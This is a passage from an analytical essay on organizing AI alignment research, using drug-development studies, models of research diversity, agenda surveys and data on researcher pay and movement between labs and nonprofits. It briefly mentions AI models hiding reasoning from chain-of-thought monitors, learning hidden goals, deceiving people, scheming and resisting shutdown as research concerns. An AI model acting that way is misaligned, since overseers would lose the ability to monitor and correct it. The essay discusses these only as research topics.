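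Suppose, with invented numbers, that approach A has a 50% chance of being sound and approach B has a 40% chance. An attempt succeeds half the time if its approach is sound and never if it isn't. A company with one attempt will choose A, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 20%. If two such companies both choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37.5%. A single company with two attempts would do better to try each approach once, which raises that chance to 40%. The average chance of success per attempt falls from 25% to 22.5%, but the two attempts no longer depend on the same approach.

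Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If two successful companies would split the market equally, a company that knows its rival has chosen A can expect 18.75% of the market's value by also choosing A and 17.5% by choosing B, so it will still choose A.

To test the model, Arora, Hasan and Miles used records of 49,866 early-stage drug projects by 3,845 companies from 1996 to 2023. They divided the projects into 241 therapeutic classes and treated each target, such as a protein that a drug acts on, as an approach. Classes with more projects per company had a greater variety of targets. One more project per company was associated with an increase in variety of 3.4 standard deviations. That increase is so large that a difference of one whole project per company is probably unusual.

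Greater variety also went with more success for the class as a whole. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a higher chance that at least one project would reach Phase I, by 26 percentage points according to the paper's abstract or 20 according to its introduction. Individual projects were less likely to succeed, as the model predicts. The study controlled for the number of companies and projects in each area, but it couldn't randomly assign company sizes, and areas that attract large companies may differ in other ways.

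Drug development for Alzheimer's disease has had too little variety. Nearly 40% of the projects that companies began between 1998 and 2008 relied on the hypothesis that the protein beta-amyloid causes the disease, and almost 60% relied on either that hypothesis or one other. The United States eventually approved three drugs that target beta-amyloid, but their benefits are very modest.

This counts against an assumption that supporters of specialization often make, that more organizations will mean more ideas. But Arora and colleagues also found that companies with a single project were more likely to try entirely new targets. Companies with several projects added variety mainly by working on known targets that few had pursued. A field with only large organizations might therefore run short of new ideas, while one with only small organizations might not fully explore many of the new ideas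 it has.

In alignment research, that would mean that newcomers and small nonprofits should introduce unusual agendas, and organizations with a portfolio, such as Resolution, should continue the promising ones that attract too few people. A frontier lab could do this too, and so could a nonprofit with five agendas and no core research. In the model, the range widens when one organization makes several attempts, even if all of them are long shots.

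### Clear verdicts and willing buyers

Drug companies get better information about their failures than alignment organizations do. Reasonable people can disagree about the results of drug trials, as Guedj and Scharfstein note, but researchers can measure whether tumors shrink, and a regulator eventually approves or rejects the drug. In alignment, a method may work on every current model and fail on a much more capable one, and a theory may produce nothing useful for eight years and then become essential.

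When results don't clearly show whether an agenda is failing, specialists can continue with it for even longer, but mixed organizations also lose some of their advantage because their managers can't tell which projects to stop. Suppose a manager has ten agendas, eight of which will fail, and tests each one. If the test is right 90% of the time, the manager will on average close 7.2 of the failing agendas and 0.2 of the good ones. If it is right only 60% of the time, those averages become 4.8 and 0.8. The mature drug companies may have chosen well because they had some evidence to judge their projects by.

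Companies can also buy promising work from others. A pharmaceutical company that buys a promising drug gets the patent, the trial data and the prospect of large sales, so it has strong reason to use the drug. But it has to judge the drug's quality. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), an analysis of more than 3,000 American drug projects, examines whether companies offer their worse drugs for license and keep the better ones. It cites one earlier study that found licensed drugs more likely to succeed than drugs companies had developed themselves, and two that found them less successful.

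Researchers usually publish their alignment ideas, so a lab can get one for free, but the lab may not use it. Even a lab with the absorptive capacity to understand the idea may not want to use it if the change would make its model slower or less capable. The best arrangement that Stettner and Lavie found relies on acquisitions, in which the buyer has already committed its money and takes on the people who know the work, whereas a lab that reads a published paper has done neither.

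A lab could get some of the benefits of an acquisition without buying a nonprofit. It could promise the nonprofit in advance that if a method passes a test they both accept, the lab will pay for a trial on its own models and give the nonprofit's researchers access during the trial. The promise would reduce the hold-up problem that Un described, and agreeing on the test would give both sides a better idea of when to stop.

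The studies also differ in whose success they measure. Stettner and Lavie looked at the value of each company, and Guedj and Scharfstein at whether managers served their shareholders. A shareholder in a failed drug company does not benefit from a competitor's success, but people who want AI to be safe can be content if nine nonprofits fail and the tenth finds a method that every lab adopts. Arora, Hasan and Miles come closest to measuring this shared kind of success, because they looked at whether anyone in a therapeutic class succeeded. But they counted reaching Phase I as success, and most drugs that get there never reach a patient outside a trial.

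## Whether separate organizations make separate bets

A group of organizations is much more likely to produce at least one success if its members can fail for different reasons. If ten organizations each pursue a project with a 5% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Now suppose all ten projects rely on one assumption, such as that future AI systems will resemble today's language models. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is, each project has a 10% chance of success. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 33%, because all ten fail if the assumption is false. If the projects are so alike that either all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 5%.

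How much a shared assumption matters depends on how likely it is to be true. In the table, every project has a 5% chance overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Independent projects that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 20% | 22% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 |
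| 5% | 100% | 5% | 1 |

Sharing an assumption that is probably true does little harm. But if the assumption has only a 10% chance of being true, ten organizations that share it are about as likely to produce at least one success as two independent ones, and even a hundred would have no more than a 10% chance. Switching five of the ten to an independent assumption that is just as unlikely would help much more than adding organizations, raising the chance of at least one success to about 18%.

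These figures don't depend on who employs the researchers, since one lab could run ten independent projects. Ten nonprofits could also all make the same bet, so specialization spreads risk only if something leads organizations to choose different approaches. Philosophers and economists have built models of what might lead them to do that.

### Scientists who want the credit

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and the theory was eventually accepted. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that science can benefit from such scientists even when the evidence is against them. If every scientist follows the evidence and chooses the most promising theory, nobody is left to find out whether that theory is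 wrong.

Kitcher's main example is a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* chemists use a method, it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited chemists and *k* measures how quickly the probability approaches *p* as chemists are added. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

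Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 60% for method A and 30% for method B. If all the chemists choose method A, they have a 60% chance of success. The best division, 53 on A and 47 on B, gives them an 89.4% chance.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to win it. As A becomes crowded, each person's chance of winning with it falls, so some chemists move to B. They stop moving when 68 are on A and 32 on B. This division gives an 88.7% chance of success and is close to the ideal one, although nobody planned it.

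This works because the prize goes to whoever turns out to be right. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer and knows each method's prospects. But alignment researchers need jobs, grants and citations long before anyone knows whether their agenda works, and they get them from people who already find it promising. This kind of credit can attract researchers to a crowded agenda instead of driving them away.

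Prize seekers can also get stuck when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose method B needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success and achieves almost nothing with one or two. If all 100 chemists work on method A, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who moved to B alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody moves. But if 15 moved together, each would have a 1% chance. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

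This is a good argument for founding organizations. A founder who brings 15 people to a neglected agenda can make working on it worthwhile for all of them, even if none would have done so alone. But a director can just as easily move a whole group to an agenda that many others already work on, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to pragmatic work as a group.

### Rivals who stay too close

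Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modeled two competing research teams that each choose a project. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it gets the whole reward. Unusual projects cost more or are less likely to succeed. Under these assumptions, the teams choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

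Separate teams may choose the same approach even when splitting up would make success more likely. Suppose two teams compete for a prize, which they split if both succeed. Approach A has a 50% chance of success, and if both teams choose it, they succeed or fail together, so each can expect 25% of the prize. Approach B has a 30% chance, independent of A. If one team switches to B, the chance that at least one team succeeds rises to 65%. But the team that switches can now expect only 22.5% of the prize, while its rival can expect 42.5%, so neither team wants to be the one that switches.

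Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics, too, work on projects that are "far too similar". This conflicts with Kitcher less than it seems to, because in both models competition produces some variety, but less than the group needs. Kitcher's prize seekers do much better than chemists who all choose the most promising method, but 15 more of them use that method than in the best division.

The teams choose the same project because either one would expect to earn less by switching, and a funder can make up the difference. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, showed in a similar model that neither companies nor society prefer correlated projects for their own sake. In the example, a bonus worth just over 2.5% of the prize would persuade one team to switch to B, which would raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points.

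Merging the rivals might also help, since Arora and colleagues found more variety in drug development where each company had more projects. But in the model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects, and stronger competition increases variety. These results leave open whether ten alignment nonprofits would explore more widely as one organization.

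A team that valued its rival's success as much as its own, as many alignment researchers might, would switch to B even if B had only a 5% chance. But the team would have to know what its rival is working on and be able to get funding for the less promising approach.

### When sharing less helps

In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that a group of researchers who learn from one another's results is sometimes more likely to find the truth if its members communicate less.

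Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though the doctors don't know that. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then updates that opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. In one version everyone sees all the results, and in another the doctors form a ring, where each sees only their own results and those of two neighbors.

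Doctors who see everyone's results agree sooner, but they are more likely to agree on the worse drug. If the new drug does badly by chance, they all see it and go back to the old one, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In the ring, someone is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to discover that it is better.

Zollman found that stubbornness can protect a group in the same way, since people with strong opinions don't give up after a little bad luck. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. A group needs disagreement that lasts long enough to test each option fairly and then ends, which Zollman called transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the ways teams find better solutions work by increasing transient diversity. In *Better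 than Best*, simulated groups whose members copied a better solution chosen at random could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

If these results carry over to alignment, separate organizations are useful partly because their staff don't share everything with each other. Perez complains that having many organizations makes communication harder, but that difficulty would then be a benefit as well as a drawback.

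Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with many other settings and found that the benefit is limited. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%, barely above the old drug's 50%. In groups of six doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and had effectively disappeared by 53%.

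Larger groups gained little from isolation, even at Zollman's original success rate. With 100 doctors, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Communicating less helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and options that are nearly equal. Speculative alignment research may fit that description, since most agendas have few people and produce little evidence of whether they are any good. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn against using such simple models to choose how much a real community should communicate. Its members can't know beforehand how different their options are, because they are still trying to find that out. And people who expect very capable AI within a few years can hardly accept research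 that takes a hundred times as long.

Groups also have better ways to avoid settling too early. In the model, adding researchers or collecting more data per round improved accuracy without the long delay. Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a related model in which researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, groups that share everything do better than rings. In another variant, some members care only about persuading the rest, and connected groups again do better. That variant is relevant to alignment research because some of the field's largest employers have a commercial interest in the answer.

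For alignment, this suggests paying a few organizations to keep testing unpopular agendas and to publish everything they find. They would provide the variety that isolation is supposed to protect, and everyone else could still use their results.

### How alike alignment organizations are

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly survey, divides the field's work into roughly 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* explains that people can belong to the same agenda because they use similar methods, have similar aims or follow the same leaders. One agenda can involve many organizations, and the same people can appear in several agendas, so the 70 agendas represent far fewer than 70 independent bets.

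Thirty-one of the entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* cover the behavior of current models, training data, the robustness of a system's goals and a large part of interpretability. The same names come up often in these entries.

| Connection | Agendas |
|---|---|
| An AI lab or "industry" is among the funders | 20 of the 27 with a funding entry |
| No lab is among the funders, but Coefficient Giving is | 5 of 27 |
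| Neither is among the funders | 2 of 27 |
| No lab is among the funders or the employers of the listed researchers | About 5 of 31 |

One of the two agendas with neither funder is AE Studio's search for neglected approaches, which the company funds itself. The other is research on whether stories about AI in training data affect how AI systems behave. The survey lists its funding as unclear, and one of the three people named in its entry is a Google DeepMind researcher.

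These figures probably exaggerate how dependent the field is. Labs are often listed as funders of an agenda because their own staff work on it, and a university group may work on the same agenda for its own reasons. The 31 agendas also leave out theory, where labs are likely to be less prominent. The survey mostly covers work that people can already write papers about, so it misses some of the strangest long shots. However, Coefficient Giving also paid for the survey itself.

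Shared funders matter less than shared assumptions, of which the survey has good examples. Its entry for sparse coding, the line of interpretability research that uses sparse autoencoders, gives the funders as "everyone, roughly", estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on it, and lists 44 outputs from about a year. Many separate organizations had made the same bet, and they were all disappointed at about the same time when the features turned out to be less useful than they had hoped.

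The survey names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of chain-of-thought monitoring. If models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, this work will also lose much of its value for all three labs at the same time.

According to the survey, the largest agenda, which includes the labs' post-training work, depends on about ten assumptions. These include that models don't learn hidden goals, that deceiving people is hard for a model that hasn't practiced it, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it from doing what they don't want. Teams at most of the labs may rely on the same assumptions.

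Agendas also cluster around some problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address why a system might resist being shut down or changed. The counts don't show how many people work on each problem, and some problems may deserve more attention than others. Still, a new organization that chose its problem by following others would be four times as likely to work on specifying values as on resistance to shutdown or change.

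Assumptions can spread between organizations. Newcomers mentored in a training program such as SPAR may later take their mentor's way of thinking to several employers. Researchers outside the labs often study the same few open models, so a peculiarity of one model can mislead all of them. People at labs, nonprofits and universities also read and comment on each other's work in the same forums.

In 2026 a commenter on one of those forums argued that the field's opinions about how hard alignment is, and whether the world is on track to build superintelligent systems safely, depend a great deal on the incentives of frontier labs, where more than half of the field's talent works. The donors expected to pay for much of the remaining work also owe their wealth to AI companies. The comment is an impression without data behind it, and the experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed didn't all agree.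 But researchers can disagree strongly about interpretability methods and still all assume that future systems will resemble current ones.

The commenter suggested that it might be better for existing fields to work on the problem on their own terms, even with worse methods. The example of the ten long shots shows how this could be true. Suppose again that ten projects share an assumption with a 10% chance of being true, which gives a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If five of them are replaced with outsiders' projects that each have only a 3% chance of success, but are independent of each other and of the remaining five, the chance of at least one success rises to about 23%, even though the average project is worse.

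One of the best arguments for programs like the Alignment Project, which paid economists and physicists to apply their own theories, is that outsiders bring different assumptions. This argument holds only as long as they keep those assumptions. An economist who spends two years reading alignment forums and applying to alignment funders may end up with the same assumptions as everyone else.

### What common tools and standards are good for

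Many researchers would answer that the field shares too little. Researchers who use different definitions and tests can't tell whether one method is better than another. If ten organizations don't hear about each other's failures and each spends a year discovering that the same idea doesn't work, the field loses nine years of work.

Shared tools can also help researchers abandon a bad bet sooner. Many researchers converged on sparse autoencoders, but they also built a common benchmark and tested the method thoroughly enough to expose its weaknesses. Ten isolated teams with their own tools might each have spent several more years blaming poor results on their own implementation.

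Labs benefit from shared tests as well. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment evaluations on each other's models, so each company had its models checked by people who had not trained them. Meetings also spread results. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that FAR.AI brought together nearly 200 people from frontier labs, universities, governments and safety organizations in July 2026. Much of the day was about the weaknesses of current methods, such as interpretations that assume the wrong structure and evaluations that use far less computing power than real deployment. People who hear about those weaknesses can avoid building on the same mistakes.

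This is a strong case for sharing tools and results, and it is compatible with wanting organizations to make different bets. The two conflict when a tool has a built-in assumption. A benchmark for sparse autoencoders helps people improve them, but a method that doesn't divide a model into features can't score well on it. Such a method will be harder to publish and to explain to a funder.

Shared lists of priorities can also make organizations' bets either more or less varied. An organization can use *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to find a topic that nobody else is working on. But if many funders use the same list to decide which proposals are relevant, applicants will rewrite their ideas to fit it, and ideas that don't fit will go unfunded.

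A funder could easily check whether the groups it supports are making separate bets by asking each one which single fact would most likely make its project worthless, and comparing the answers. If eight out of ten name the same fact, the next grant should probably go to someone who names a different one, even if the proposal is somewhat weaker. Groups could publish their answers alongside their results, so that researchers choosing an agenda could see which assumptions too many people already depend on.

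## Where researchers go and what follows

A field can leave core research to labs and speculative research to everyone else, but its mix of the two then depends on where researchers choose to work. They choose jobs for the pay, the colleagues, the computing power and the hope of making a difference. If the people best able to lead speculative work move to labs and do core research there, the field loses its mix even though every organization keeps to its specialty.

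### Who works where

The 2026 estimate that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He made it in the discussion of the post *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, weighting each person by talent. The estimate is his impression, made without a list of people or a way to measure their talent.

Plain headcounts give the labs a smaller share. Olson (2026) describes the estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* as rough. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and about 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI. A forum user's list from September 2025 has about 620 people at technical safety organizations, but only 85 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.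 The two counts are clearly based on different definitions of who works on safety.

By the list's own figures, the three labs have about 14% of the field, so for Habryka to be right, the average lab researcher would have to count for more than six times as much as a researcher elsewhere. With Olson's figure for the labs and the list's figure for everyone else, the labs have about 41%, and the factor would only have to exceed 1.4. A factor of 1.4 is easy to believe because labs can choose among the best applicants, but that doesn't make a factor of six easy to believe.

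The labs' share is probably rising. Ryan Kidd said in an early 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, while the whole field grew by about 25%. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with established mentors for about three months.

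MATS is a good place to see where newcomers go, because it had trained 446 people by then. Kidd said 80% of them had found permanent work in AI safety, counting some independent researchers who live on grants. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* adds that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups.

How the rest divide between labs and other employers is much less clear. The newest figures come from a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. For one recent group of 18 respondents, the results put 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs. These categories must overlap, and MATS doesn't define them, so the figures can't show what share of alumni work for each kind of employer. Alumni also chose whether to answer, and those with good jobs were probably more likely to do so.

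Older surveys are clearer but may be out of date. In a 2024 MATS survey, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, 49% of alumni were employed or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed one group until December 2024. By then, a third were working independently, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 17% had no job and only 6% worked at technical safety organizations. Most had aimed to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding.

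Labs can therefore shape the field without hiring many people. Someone who spends a year preparing for a lab's interviews learns the skills that labs want, and keeps them even if the lab turns them down.

### Pay

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares pay at government bodies, AI companies and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kidd gave further figures in the interview, some of which were guesses.

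| Employer | Yearly pay for technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000–109,000 | *Regulating AI Agents* |
| FAR.AI, research scientists | $100,000–170,000 | Kidd |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | *Regulating AI Agents* |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | *Regulating AI Agents* |
| Leading AI companies in Europe, senior roles | $241,000–422,000, some above $724,000 | *Regulating AI Agents* |
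| Frontier labs, junior engineers | About $350,000 | Kidd |

The pay figures for the European companies don't include shares. Kidd would bet that mid-level safety staff at the labs earn over $1 million a year, but has no private data. FAR.AI may also have raised its pay since Kidd heard the figure.

Universities don't have a separate pay scale for alignment. The nearest evidence on the pay gap comes from a study that Aghion and colleagues cite, in which biologists gave up 20–30% of their pay for scientific freedom. The gap is probably wider in AI, because newcomers there can earn $350,000 and few employers of biologists pay newcomers that much.

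METR's salary range overlaps with those of the AI companies, so nonprofits don't have to pay poorly. Their salaries depend partly on what funders will support. Raising a researcher's salary from $135,000, the middle of FAR.AI's range, to $350,000 costs $215,000 a year, or about $13 million a year for the 62 extra speculative researchers the funder needed in the earlier example. Coefficient Giving could afford that, but it couldn't offer shares in a company that may double in value, and the labs could respond by paying more.

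### How an outside team falls apart

Suppose a nonprofit pursuing a speculative agenda has two senior researchers, who each supervise two junior ones. One of the seniors leaves for a lab. The other can't take on more people, so the two juniors without a supervisor leave too. The lab has gained one person, but the agenda has lost three of its six researchers and may lose the rest, because the remaining team may be too small to continue.

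A long project can lose its leaders even if the rate of departures is modest. If a project has two senior researchers and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both are still there after five years is about 20%. If the yearly chance of leaving is 5%, it is about 60%. An agenda that needs ten years is therefore very sensitive to small changes in what its leaders could earn elsewhere.

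There is good evidence that AI researchers in general move toward companies. *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025) cites a study that traced the careers of over 60,000 computer scientists and found that 8% had moved from universities to industry. Such moves had risen sharply over the previous decade, especially among highly cited machine learning researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study that found that 25% of AI researchers at five leading research institutions move to industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry.

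None of these figures is specific to alignment, and they don't show how much of the attraction is money. Equipment also attracts researchers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

For alignment itself, most of the evidence is individual careers. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes nearly seven years of freedom to investigate large questions about AI, including whether advanced systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. Carlsmith called this time and space a privilege that many people in AI wish for, before leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. The new job may well be more useful, but the funder lost someone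 who had led a team on questions with no obvious product to a lab that wanted help with a model already in use.

The shortage of mentors is also well documented. In late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders described a lack of senior people to supervise others, even at organizations with money to hire. Labs have the same problem. Kidd had heard of one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 people to supervise. These accounts show that mentors are scarce but not that the labs caused the scarcity, since any fast-growing field would run short of mentors.

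The claim that whole agendas collapse for lack of senior staff is an inference from staff numbers. The best-known specialized organizations that changed course did so for other reasons. MIRI lost confidence in alignment research, and Conjecture ran short of money.

Kidd divides researchers into connectors, who turn theoretical arguments into new research agendas; iterators, who advance existing agendas by experiment; and amplifiers, who manage and support other people. Most organizations want iterators. Kidd said of connectors that "No one is hiring these people", because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organizations, so a newcomer who wants a job has good reason to train as an iterator.

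That preference doesn't have to mean losing talent to the labs, though. An organization built around one agenda needs one or two people to set its direction and many more to run experiments, wherever it is. The preference may also change, since most of the technical organizations interviewed in late 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

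Researchers outside the labs are not disappearing either. Three large machine learning conferences had 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences, according to a count that used a language model to classify papers. Only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available had a link to a known safety organization or funder. Most of the growth came from researchers with no such link, who are presumably mostly at universities. Few of them chose subjects that labs neglect. For example, only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 were about agent foundations, although much work on that subject never goes to such conferences.

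The greatest danger to balance across the field is therefore a gradual change in what people work on. If labs had 60% of the field's talent and did no speculative work, everyone else would have to devote a quarter of their effort to it for the field as a whole to reach 10%. If labs had 80%, the others would have to devote half their effort, and at 90%, all of it. The case for letting some lab researchers do speculative work therefore grows stronger as labs attract more talent.

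### People who leave the labs

People also move the other way. Cammarata worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Training programs produce founders too. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and another thought the program had sped up the agenda behind Timaeus by more than a year. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a new track for founders.

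But researchers who leave a lab often join another, as Jan Leike did. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Such a move shifts a researcher from one lab to another without adding anyone to the organizations outside the labs.

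Private investors have funded a much larger movement of researchers out of established companies. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies, or "neolabs", that raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. A well-funded company with no customers to satisfy could, in principle, pursue very long shots.

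The stated aims of SSI and Thinking Machines Lab suggest that they mainly build AI. SSI, which has reportedly raised $8 billion, describes its purpose as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It intends to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. Thinking Machines Lab wants to build AI that extends human will and judgment, and sells Tinker, a service for customizing models. Either company may be doing speculative alignment research, but only slightly more than half of the neolabs have published any code, often just as a demonstration. If SSI found a new way to align a system and kept it secret, other developers and researchers couldn't use or check it.

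If neolabs spent 1% of this money on speculative alignment research, the $115 million a year would pay for about 380 researchers at the $300,000 assumed earlier. But investors expect a return, and a neolab that hires a senior theorist to help build its product draws that person away from nonprofits, just as a frontier lab would. Tinker may be more useful to outside researchers than any alignment work at these companies, since Kidd reports that many MATS fellows want to use it.

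Labs fund fellowships that bring in outsiders without making them employees. Anthropic pays for independent research on alignment, interpretability and security, and Google places students in its research teams for several months. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows usually have no authority over what a company releases, and that OpenAI did not explain how it would use their findings. Fellowships also let a lab observe people before hiring them, so a fellowship may lead a researcher to leave a university for good.

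### Whether to join a lab

People who favor joining a lab argue that labs have the systems that matter most. Chandar and Frazier (2026) concede much of this in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They write that lab researchers use models months ahead of the public ones, and that for each day of human labor, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for the median OpenAI researcher. Someone inside can also change a model before millions of people use it. Carlsmith, for example, can help write the principles that Claude follows, which outsiders can only comment on.

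Opponents think a company will influence its researchers more than they influence it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Some of the pressure may be commercial. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. However, job openings don't show the makeup of current staff, and a company can hire salespeople without cutting research.

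Opponents also argue that labs use safety research to make their products more capable, as they did with training on human feedback, and that confidentiality agreements may stop researchers from taking their best ideas elsewhere. Kidd accepts that nearly all safety research also improves capabilities, but doubts that anyone can avoid this, and thinks someone else would soon have developed training on human feedback anyway. Chandar and Frazier say that friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas have left for labs, and worry that society may lose the independent experts it needs to govern what the labs build.

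Where someone with a speculative idea should work depends largely on which models the research needs. Kidd thinks much interpretability research can use open models somewhat behind the frontier, because they are as capable as the frontier models of about a year earlier. Research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from the newest models. A theorist trying to define agency may need neither, though an unreleased model could help with proofs.

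If a researcher's idea needs a lab's models, the case for joining the lab is stronger, but the researcher should expect urgent work to interrupt their research. A senior person can ask for protected time and a small team before signing the contract. After the Superalignment team's experience, nobody should treat such a promise as secure, but someone the lab badly wants to keep can threaten to leave if it is broken. A new graduate doesn't have that power and will probably work on whatever the team needs.

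If the idea doesn't need a lab, the opponents' advice is better, although following it costs the researcher a lot of money. A newcomer also has to find a mentor outside the labs. Kidd expects most new agendas to come from experienced researchers and from experts in other subjects, and would not advise a strong iterator to give up experiments to look for a new paradigm. For a 23-year-old with an unusual idea, a doctorate under a sympathetic supervisor may be safer than joining a lab or taking a one-year grant.

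### Working on both sides

The choice is hard partly because taking one job usually means giving up the other. A visiting post could let a nonprofit researcher spend six months testing an idea on a lab's models, with their old job kept open. MATS is considering residencies of one to two years for senior researchers. A lab could also lend a senior researcher to a nonprofit for a year and keep paying their salary, which would let the nonprofit in the earlier example keep its two juniors. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already mentor MATS fellows, which eases the shortage of supervisors, but those fellows mostly learn their mentors' research agendas.

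Joint appointments would let professors keep their students and choose their own research questions while spending a day or two a week at a lab. But confidentiality may prevent a professor from using what they learn at the lab in a student's paper, and a professor who gets most of their income from the lab may avoid questions it dislikes. The contract should list exactly what is secret and let the professor publish everything else without the lab's approval. The university should pay enough of the salary that the professor could afford to give up the lab's part.

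Giving outside researchers long-term model access, as suggested earlier, removes one reason for them to move to a lab. They could run their experiments on the lab's computers, under the same security rules as its staff. The lab would keep control of the model's weights, while the researchers would still choose their own questions.
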